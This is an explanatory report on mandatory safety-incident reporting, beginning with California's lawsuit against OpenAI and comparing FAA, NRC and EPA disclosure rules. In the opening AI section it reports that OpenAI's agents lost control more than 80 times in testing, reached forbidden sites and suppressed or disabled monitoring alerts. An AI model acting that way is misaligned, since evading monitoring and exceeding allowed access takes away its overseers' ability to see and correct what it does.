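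The available remedies probably mattered too. In this suit, the state seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but it also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. The total could be far higher, because California courts sometimes count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably still matter more than the money.

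#### More than 80 incidents

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of them.

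The two counts may not cover the same kind of event. Bonta's public statement refers to "80 known incidents", and some coverage calls them cyber incidents, while the complaint describes losses of control. IBTimes UK cautions that the number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website could be on the same list as the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had promised two months earlier to disclose incidents even if it was unsure of their significance, so a gap of more than 50 would need explaining. The company might still be reviewing the older cases, or it might not consider all of them incidents.

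California got the number by asking for it during an investigation backed by subpoenas, much as the European Commission asked OpenAI for a count in November. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of the 80, if nobody was hurt and no deception met the law's last condition.

A few incidents might come closer to SB 53's definition. According to the complaint described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this to California if it met all the conditions of the deception category. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company filed one.

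#### The subpoenas and OpenAI's reply

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's claim that OpenAI left "detailed questions" unanswered.

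This dispute is hard to judge from the state's description alone. Companies often answer a broad subpoena in stages and object to parts of it, and seven weeks isn't long for records covering thousands of agents. But a list of known incidents should be among the easier things to produce, particularly if OpenAI had already counted them.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and the September framework. He promised to keep working constructively with the Attorney General. Earlier, when the subpoena arrived, he said OpenAI had notified the affected organizations and would provide information about the breach.

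Pusateri has a point about other developers. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI also published more about the Hugging Face breach than any reporting law required. But Pusateri's statement, as the Associated Press and CBS News quote it, doesn't address the figure of 80 or the state's account of the subpoenas.

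Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had yet ruled on them. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand the full list of incidents through civil discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, and can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce it.

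## Aviation: reporting defects before they cause a crash

Aircraft manufacturers, like AI developers, usually learn about a danger in their product before the government does. Since 1970, US regulations have required them to report certain defects even if nobody has been hurt. In 2020, Congress decided that they should also disclose dangers before the government approves a design. Pilots and other aviation workers can report problems confidentially to NASA, and aircraft operators must report accidents to an independent investigator.

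### The manufacturer's defect report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airplane's design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate holder must then report certain problems under the regulation 14 CFR 21.3. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule, explains why the agency wanted this requirement. Airlines already reported some safety problems in 1969, but manufacturers had the expertise to judge how serious a defect was. When critics of the plan pointed to closer liaison between the agency and manufacturers, the FAA replied that it had always sought this but that it was no substitute for a regulation.

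The regulation lists 13 kinds of occurrence, including engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, leaks of flammable fluid near an ignition source, and flight control malfunctions that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also lists the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument during a flight. None of these has to involve an injury. An airliner can normally land safely after one engine fails, but the manufacturer may still have to report the failure.

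The manufacturer must report a failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has caused one of these occurrences. It must also report a defect that it determines *could* cause one, if the product has left its quality system.

Suppose an engine maker tests some leftover metal and finds that a batch of turbine blades it has already shipped is weaker than it should be. None of the blades has broken, but the company must report the defect because the regulation covers defects that "could" cause an engine failure. If it covered only past occurrences, the company could wait until an engine failed in flight. Most of the AI laws don't require companies to report a laboratory result like this.

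"Could" is also vague, and the regulation attaches no probability to it. The duty doesn't cover everything a manufacturer learns in a laboratory. If the company finds the weak blades before they leave the factory, it can scrap them without telling anyone.

#### The 24-hour clock

The company must report within 24 hours of determining that it has a reportable problem, though a report due on a weekend can wait until Monday. The report should include whatever the company knows about the aircraft, the part and the nature of the failure, so the company can't wait until it has found the cause.

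But the regulation sets no deadline for making this determination. If engineers first suspect a problem with the blades on 1 March and conclude on 20 April that the blades could cause an engine failure, the report is due on 21 April. The Illinois AI law, whose deadline runs from a reasonable belief, is stricter on this point.

Another regulation partly makes up for this. Most large American manufacturers have an "organization designation authorization", under which the FAA lets a unit of their own employees carry out some of the agency's certification work. According to the FAA, these companies must notify it, unprompted, of any condition that "could result in a finding of unsafe condition", which is broader than the list of 13 occurrences. Their FAA-approved procedures must also cover how they monitor and investigate problems in service, so they can't lawfully avoid reports by not looking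 for problems.

Manufacturers don't have to report a failure that has already happened if someone else has reported it to the FAA, which avoids duplicate reports. They also don't have to report it if they themselves determine that bad maintenance caused it.

If a defect report leads the FAA to decide that a product is unsafe, the agency can make the manufacturer propose a design change. It can then order operators to adopt the change through a legally binding *airworthiness directive*.

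### What Boeing did not adequately disclose

The defect report mainly covers products that have left the factory. The worst omission in the Boeing 737 MAX case came earlier, while the FAA was still reviewing the design.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and moved them, which changed how the airplane handled. To meet the FAA's handling standards, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. It also allowed MCAS, previously limited to high altitude, to act at fairly low altitudes and speeds.

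According to the FAA, investigators generally found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed these changes to the agency. In its safety assessments, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated once, but not if it activated repeatedly. The software could also rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false data from such a sensor caused MCAS to push an airplane's nose down repeatedly. Both airplanes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

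The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the stronger version, while key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. A manufacturer can therefore tell a regulator something without the right officials learning of it.

### Disclosure during certification

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The disclosure duty it created, in section 44704(e) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, covers large passenger and cargo airplanes. It applies both to companies seeking a type certificate and to those that already have one. They are to give the FAA "safety critical information" of five kinds:

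- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the airplane's flight path or operate a critical control without a command from the crew;
- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle, including how they tell pilots what mode they are in;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome;
- any handling problem that would break the FAA's rules if software didn't correct it;
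- safety assessments of the automated systems above, and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS would fall under several of these headings. It moved a control surface without a command, and Boeing had added it to correct a handling problem.

The words "hazardous" and "catastrophic" have fairly exact meanings in aviation. In the FAA's proposed definitions for this duty, a catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. A hazardous failure might leave the crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the crew. Under long-standing guidance, a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours. A widely used draft of the guidance allows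 up to one hazardous failure in ten million hours, which the same fleet would fly in a little over three years.

FAA engineers can use numbers like these to challenge a manufacturer's classification of a failure. But the numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Investigators concluded that Boeing should have classified MCAS failures as catastrophic, but Boeing's assessments had rated them less severe.

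#### When a company must update its disclosures

The Act also covers "newly discovered information" and changes to a design or analysis that would materially alter what the company previously submitted. If Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS could move the stabilizer by 0.55 degrees, it would have had to send a correction when the figure rose to 2.5 degrees.

Congress left the deadlines to the FAA. Under the agency's 2024 proposal, a company would submit its safety critical information within a year of applying for a certificate or six months before it hopes to get one, whichever is earlier. The one-year limit would apply to any project expected to take more than 18 months. The company would then have three business days to report any discovery that materially altered the information. The FAA's example is a company that finds it has misstated the likelihood of a hazard.

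Companies with existing certificates would have 90 days to submit anything they knew but hadn't yet disclosed. They wouldn't have to re-examine old designs or interview former employees. But a company would be treated as knowing anything known to any current manager or any employee involved in certification. This would make it harder for a company to claim ignorance on the grounds that its executives were never told.

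The information would have to go to the FAA itself, not to the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress separately told the FAA to require companies that want to amend a certificate to list all new systems and planned changes in a single document at the start. Boeing had certified the MAX by amending the certificate for earlier 737s.

#### Penalties

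A company that knowingly violates the disclosure provisions faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and a chance for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. If someone with an airline pilot's certificate knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on the company's behalf, the FAA must revoke the certificate. Congress probably had in mind the Boeing technical pilots who had dealt with the FAA over training for the MAX.

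A million-dollar fine is very little for Boeing, but the FAA can also refuse or revoke a type certificate. The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The threat of losing permission to fly is a much stronger reason to be candid than the fine.

#### An unfinished rule

The Act instructs the FAA to require disclosure, so its practical force depends on a regulation that the agency still hadn't finished more than five years later. In March 2026 the agency extended its interim policy again. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* asks companies to identify safety critical information in their certification plans, update it promptly, and report a design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it. But the notice states that it doesn't have "the force and effect of law".

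The FAA argues that companies already have to provide most of this information to show that a design meets its standards, even if they don't label it safety critical. That's fair, but Boeing also had to show compliance when it sought approval for the MAX. The penalty clause is also awkward because it punishes companies for violating paragraphs written as instructions to the FAA. A company could argue that it can't violate them until the agency issues a binding requirement.

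A newer regulation fills some of the gap. Since 3 November 2025, the FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) has prohibited knowingly omitting a material fact from the records it covers, as well as making intentionally false statements. An earlier draft would also have prohibited honest mistakes. Airlines, pilots and manufacturers objected that this would discourage people from volunteering safety information, and the FAA removed that prohibition. A company can still lose an approval if it made an honest mistake in the records concerning it.

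### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Defect reports depend on what a company tells the government, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from individuals, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

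The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 but found that people were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over their licenses, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still provides most of the funding.

#### Confidentiality and protection from sanctions

A person sends NASA a report with a detachable strip containing their name and contact details. Analysts read the report and may call the person with questions. NASA then removes identifying information and returns the strip as proof of filing. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who may be able to fix them.

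The FAA may not use these reports as evidence in an enforcement action, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. It can still learn about the same event in another way, such as from radar. Even then, it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they meet these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
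- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

For example, a pilot might accidentally fly at the wrong altitude on 1 June and report it to NASA by 11 June. If the FAA sees the error on radar, it can still record a violation, but it won't suspend the pilot's certificate as long as the other conditions are met. A pilot who deliberately ignored an instruction would not get this protection.

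NASA doesn't keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It passes them on with the names attached, sending accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigator, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department.

The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976 and has recently received roughly 100,000 a year. The reports can help reveal that a hazard exists, but they can't show how often it occurs, because reporting is voluntary and NASA generally doesn't verify the accounts. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots want protection from a penalty.

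The system is also less suited to revealing design hazards. After the first MAX crash, a pilot used it to complain that the flight manual was badly inadequate. Pilots could describe what the airplane did and what their manuals lacked, but they couldn't have supplied Boeing's analysis of MCAS.

Other voluntary programs send information directly to the FAA. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* generally prevents the agency from releasing these reports, which protects the people who file them but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the FAA acts on them. Manufacturers also need better ways to find hazards in their own companies. In April 2024, the FAA issued a rule extending safety management systems to them, partly because Congress had ordered it to (FAA, 2024).

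### Accident notification

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is independent of the FAA. Another regulation, 49 CFR part 830, requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and to file a written report within 10 days. An accident is an event during a flight that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft.

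The operator, usually an airline, must also notify the NTSB immediately of certain serious incidents in which no one dies, including a flight control malfunction, a fire in flight or a crew member who becomes unable to work. Because the operator reports these events, the NTSB doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer to decide whether its product was at fault. The board can investigate and recommend changes, but only the FAA can order them.

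### When reports were late or ignored

Manufacturers still decide whether many problems are serious enough to report. In 2017 Boeing discovered that most MAX airplanes had a faulty alert, which was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors that measure the angle of the nose against the oncoming air disagreed. Boeing concluded that the fault didn't affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It didn't tell the FAA until after the first crash, more than a year after discovering the fault. The FAA also judged the fault low risk, so Boeing's decision may have been defensible given what it knew. But the agency couldn't assess the fault itself, or connect it to MCAS, until Boeing reported it.

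A regulator may also respond too weakly to a danger it knows about. In December 2018, weeks after the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the airplane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It had ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, but it let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened three months later. The FAA already had both the warning and the power to ground the airplane, so a shortage of reports was no longer the main problem.

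In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that from October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data before the collision but hadn't closed the helicopter route.

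## Nuclear power: complete and accurate information under license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial power reactor in the United States and keeps its own inspectors at the plants, but it also requires operators to report many kinds of events within hours and their suppliers to report dangerous defects. Anything a licensee tells the agency must be complete. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio broke this rule in 2001 while its reactor was corroding.

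### Event notices and written reports

Under 10 CFR 50.72, the operator must call the NRC about an event as soon as practical, and no later than one of three time limits. The table lists the main events in the July 2026 text, from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

| Time limit | What the operator must report |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | Declaring an emergency; an authorized departure from the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its license |
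| 4 hours | Starting a shutdown that the technical specifications require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; a safety-related event for which the company plans a press release |
| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its main safety barriers; a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job; sending a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital |

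The NRC says it needs these calls because it may have to act immediately or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. The second reason explains why the press release is included.

The words "could have prevented" make the eight-hour category fairly broad. If a technician discovers that both pumps for cooling the reactor after a shutdown have the wrong fuses and wouldn't start, the operator has to call the NRC, even if nobody has needed the pumps. If only one pump has the wrong fuse and the other could do the whole job, the operator doesn't have to call. The category also includes errors in design and analysis, so an engineer can discover a reportable problem by rechecking an old calculation.

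After the first call, the operator must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition and the results of its own assessments. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so it can't wait until it has an explanation to notify the NRC.

The operator explains the event later, in a written report required by a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73. It has 60 days from discovering the event to describe its causes, its safety consequences, the corrective action and any similar events at the plant. The NRC extended the deadline from 30 days in amendments that took effect in January 2001, published in the Federal Register as *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000). Sixty days is a long time, but the operator will already have reported urgent events by phone. The NRC publishes the written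 reports, so other operators and the public can read them.

### Defects at suppliers

A reactor operator may not know that a valve is defective until it fails, but its manufacturer might find out from a test. The rules known as Part 21 (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*) have therefore applied to suppliers as well as operators since the 1970s. A company must report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. The rules also cover firms that sell safety-related design, analysis or testing, so a consultant may have to report a mistake in its own calculations.

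The time limits run one after another. Suppose a manufacturer completes a document on Monday 2 March 2026 recording that a batch of valves departs from the purchase specification:

1. It has 60 days, until 1 May, to evaluate whether the valves could create a substantial safety hazard.
2. If it concludes on 1 May that they could, its staff have five working days, until 8 May, to inform a director or responsible officer.
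3. That person has two days, until 10 May, to notify the NRC, and 30 days, until 7 June, to send a written report.

The first notice could therefore arrive 69 days after the manufacturer documented the problem. But if the manufacturer can't finish its evaluation by 1 May, it must send the NRC an interim report by then, describing the problem and when it expects to finish. So the NRC can learn about a possible defect before the manufacturer has reached a conclusion. Aircraft manufacturers have no comparable deadline for reaching a conclusion.

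A valve maker may also be unable to judge the hazard, because it doesn't know what each plant uses the valve for. In that case it has five working days to tell its customers, who then do the evaluation.

The 60 days start when the company completes the documentation that first identifies the problem, so a company can get more time by delaying the paperwork. As in aviation, companies generally don't have to report a defective part that never leaves the factory.

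Part 21 lets the NRC check a company's decision not to report a problem. Companies must keep their evaluations for five years, even for problems they judged harmless, and let the NRC inspect them. A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the agency can personally face a civil penalty, and willful violations can be crimes. Nuclear plant operators usually satisfy Part 21 through their event reports, so they don't have to report the same defect twice.

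### Completeness and omissions

Another rule, 10 CFR 50.9 (NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*), requires the information that licensees and applicants give the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to the records the NRC requires them to keep. Information is material, roughly, if it could influence a decision by the agency's staff.

A ban on false statements, such as California's for AI developers, covers an omission only if it makes the rest of the statement misleading. Under the NRC's rule, leaving out a material fact is a violation in itself. For example, an operator might write that workers inspected the top of the reactor at each of the last three refuelings and saw no leaks. That could be true, but if thick deposits hid a third of the area, the statement would be incomplete, because the NRC would want to know how much the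 workers could see.

An operator can violate section 50.9 without intending to deceive anyone. The NRC had taken this view of false statements before it adopted the section in 1987. In 1976 it ruled that a Virginia utility had made material false statements, partly by failing to mention a geological fault at the site of its North Anna plant. A federal appeals court agreed in 1978 that an omission could count as a false statement, even without intent to deceive. Section 50.9 made the duty to give complete and accurate information explicit and let the NRC penalize an incomplete answer without accusing the company of lying.

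The completeness requirement applies only to information that a company provides or records, so a second paragraph of the rule covers information the company might otherwise withhold. A licensee must report, without being asked, any information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. It must do so within two working days, according to FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information*. The duty applies where no other rule already requires a report, so it can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the lists of reportable events.

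However, a licensee breaks this second rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant. If its engineers overlook a warning sign or never assess it, the rule does not require the licensee to report it. An internal email calling the problem serious would presumably make a violation much easier for the NRC to prove.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. Its control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, pass through metal tubes called nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks around similar nozzles. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole.

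In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their past inspections and plans for new ones. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a delay. Davis-Besse's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling, in spring 2002.

#### What the operator told the NRC

Prosecutors later alleged that company representatives had assured the NRC that past inspections were good enough for the plant to run safely until February or March 2002, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*.

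Those inspections were much worse than the company had suggested. Leaks of cooling water, which contains boric acid, had left hardened deposits of the acid on the reactor's lid. Workers hadn't fully removed the deposits, which had hidden many of the nozzles from view. The company's first written answer didn't make this clear, though few facts mattered more to an NRC engineer deciding whether the plant could wait.

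NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down but did not issue it. Instead, they accepted the company's offer to stop the reactor on 16 February.

#### What workers found

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered a cavity about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Boric acid had eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Over that area, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, held in the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining held, and nobody was hurt. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent damage to the core.

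Operators must report serious degradation of a main safety barrier, such as a hole like this, within eight hours. But deposits had covered the hole, and nobody could report it before it was found. The NRC's best chance of learning about the danger in time was a complete answer to its question in 2001.

#### Penalties

In 2005 the NRC fined the company a record $5.45 million for failing to stop the leak, according to the news report *Nuclear plant owner fined $28 million*. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community service projects in exchange for deferred criminal prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had "knowingly made false representations" to the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*.

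According to Corporate Crime Reporter, a grand jury indicted two former employees and a former contractor, and a design engineer reached his own deferred prosecution agreement. Juries later convicted the two former employees and acquitted the contractor. Neither convicted man went to prison.

The criminal charges required prosecutors to show that people knew their statements were false. The NRC could have found a violation of section 50.9 without proving what anyone knew, if the letters omitted something material.

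The plant stayed closed for two years, and FirstEnergy spent around $600 million on repairs and replacement power, about 18 times the fine and the settlement combined. The corrosion would have forced a long closure even if the company had been honest, but the NRC also had to approve the restart.

### Resident inspectors and the license

A company needs a license to run a reactor, and the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke that license. The agency can also order a shutdown or impose a fine for each day of a violation. An operator that hides a danger therefore risks losing the income from the whole plant.

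The NRC normally stations at least two *resident inspectors* at each operating plant. They work there full time, and the operator must give them the same immediate access that regular employees have. The operator is not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors watch safety tests, read control room logs, and review the database where workers record problems, most of them minor. If a log shows that a pump failed, an inspector can check whether the operator should have called the NRC and whether it did.

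Davis-Besse had resident inspectors too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognized their importance or fully passed them on. Even with unrestricted access, the NRC needed an accurate account from the company's own engineers, who had a better idea of what was under the deposits.

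The NRC may soon have fewer people to do this checking. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that a February 2026 staff plan could cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the agency has also proposed an optional quality assurance system for some new reactors, which would let the NRC drop some oversight of suppliers.

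The reporting rules may change as well. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish the requirement that operators notify it of non-emergency events within one, four or eight hours. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) reports that the agency agreed to consider the issue in a rulemaking. The institute argued that operators already tell the resident inspectors about these events. That argument is somewhat persuasive while inspectors are at the plant every day, but less so if the NRC cuts their hours.

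A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In September 2026 the agency proposed changes to defect reporting and to the notices for nonemergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC says the wider package would remove outdated requirements while maintaining safety.

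### The industry's private exchange

Nuclear operators also report problems to each other. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor. Operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there too, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

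The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every American operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. Members report equipment failures and other events to INPO, including many too minor for the NRC's lists, and its staff look for patterns and circulate warnings. INPO also sends teams of experienced people from other plants to evaluate and grade each plant. A bad grade can raise the owner's insurance costs and embarrass its chief executive in front of the rest of the industry.

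INPO keeps most of this confidential so that members will be frank. By agreement, the NRC receives some of the event information, and its inspectors can generally read an evaluation at the plant. But the NRC doesn't normally keep a copy, and it has no routine access to members' frank discussions. It would struggle to use the evaluations to compare plants or to follow one plant's decline over ten years.

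The public sees even less. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, sued for the NRC's copies of INPO event reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't customarily release such information to the public.

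## Chemicals: reporting test results that show substantial risk

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has no resident inspectors at chemical plants, so it depends heavily on companies to report what their own safety tests find. Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to report evidence of a serious danger even if the chemical has never hurt anyone.

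Congress worried that manufacturers had been slow to disclose such evidence. EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics. By early 1973, manufacturers knew of unpublished Italian experiments in which vinyl chloride gave rats a rare liver cancer. A year later, B.F. Goodrich disclosed that some of its workers had died of the same cancer. If section 8(e) had been in force, the rat experiments alone should have led to a report.

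### The duty in section 8(e)

One sentence in the U.S. Code sets out the duty for anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, they must "immediately inform" the EPA's administrator, unless they know the administrator has already been adequately informed. Pesticides, drugs and food additives fall under other laws.

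The EPA (2003) has published guidance on how it reads each part of this sentence. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* points out that the duty is binding but the guidance isn't. A company can therefore argue for a different reading, though it risks a penalty if it is wrong.

#### Obtaining information

A company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does, even if no manager has seen it. If a staff toxicologist reads an alarming result on a Monday, the company obtains it that day, although the board may not hear of it until May.

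The EPA also counts information that a prudent person in a company's position could be expected to have, so a company can't protect itself by not reading a laboratory's report.

Employees who can appreciate the significance of a result have a personal duty to report it. Their employer can take over that duty by setting up an internal procedure, but it must then tell them in writing whether it sent the information to the EPA. If it didn't, it must also remind them that the law protects their right to report it themselves. The officials in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

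#### Substantial risk

Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The company is not allowed to weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk.

The EPA gives little weight to how much contact people have with a chemical when the effect is cancer, birth defects, genetic mutations, death, or serious or prolonged incapacitation. In these cases, it treats the chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence of exposure. For most environmental effects, the potential for significant exposure matters too. For example, a company should report that a chemical builds up strongly in fish if the chemical could also spread widely and has some nontrivial harmful effect.

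The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, but it should reliably connect the effect to the chemical. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can be enough. Two weak signs together can also be enough, such as dizziness among exposed workers and early experimental results showing nerve damage.

Companies don't have to report a result that merely confirms a chemical's well-established danger, or information they got entirely from a scientific journal or newspaper. These exceptions keep the EPA from receiving the same warning many times.

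#### The 30-day period

The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days after the company obtains the information, and the agency must receive the notice by then. Until 2003, the limit was 15 working days. The agency extended it partly because a separate law on federal paperwork discourages agencies from demanding written answers in less than 30 days. It acknowledged that section 8(e) would have justified a shorter limit.

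Thirty days is a generous reading of "immediately", but the period is already running while a company's staff debate what the result means. In an emergency, such as a spill that seriously threatens to kill people or give them cancer, the company should telephone as soon as it knows.

### From the laboratory to the filing

Suppose a company sells an industrial solvent and hires a laboratory to test it on pregnant rats. On Monday 2 March 2026, technicians find malformed fetuses in 9 of the 25 litters exposed to the highest dose. They find none in the 25 litters that weren't exposed, which suggests that the solvent is responsible. The case would then proceed as follows:

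1. On 4 March, the laboratory emails the figures to the company's toxicologist, who understands what they mean. The company has now obtained the information. A cautious lawyer would count from 2 March, because the guidance also makes companies responsible for what their agents learn.
2. On 20 March, managers discuss the result. Some object that the dose was far higher than any worker would encounter, and others want to wait for the final report. Neither is a good reason to delay, because the effect is a birth defect and the company already sells the solvent.
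3. By 3 April, or 1 April on the cautious count, the EPA must receive the notice. It should identify the solvent, describe the malformations, and summarize the study and any other supporting data. The company can send it by certified mail or use the electronic option that the EPA introduced in 2014.
4. On 15 June, the laboratory completes its report, which reveals a weaker effect at a lower dose. The company has until 15 July to send this too. It would also have 30 days to answer any questions from the EPA.

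The EPA estimates that a first notice takes an average of 27 hours to prepare. The test result alone means the company must notify the EPA, even though the solvent has injured nobody and the company may believe it never will. In California, no test result alone creates such a duty for an AI developer.

Filing a notice doesn't stop the company from selling the solvent. The EPA has to decide whether to order more tests, restrict the solvent or do nothing. The company can argue in its notice that the rats' reaction is weak evidence of how the solvent affects people, and the agency's scientists can judge that argument.

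Failing to file can lead to criminal prosecution or a civil penalty, which can now reach nearly $50,000 for each day of a violation.

### The audit program of the 1990s

By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies had many reportable studies in their files. Companies had told the agency that they were discouraged from auditing their files because finding an old study could lead to very high penalties. That February, the EPA (1991) offered a one-time program to companies that would search their files voluntarily.

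Participants paid a fixed $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in people and $6,000 for most others, up to $1 million per company. Outside the program, the maximum penalty was then $25,000 a day, so a company that had withheld one animal study for a year could have faced a penalty of about $9 million instead of $6,000.

Companies sent in roughly 10,000 studies through the audit. The EPA Alumni Association puts all substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000, so the audit may account for nearly half of them. Even if these sources count submissions differently, companies had clearly failed to report many studies in the first 14 years.

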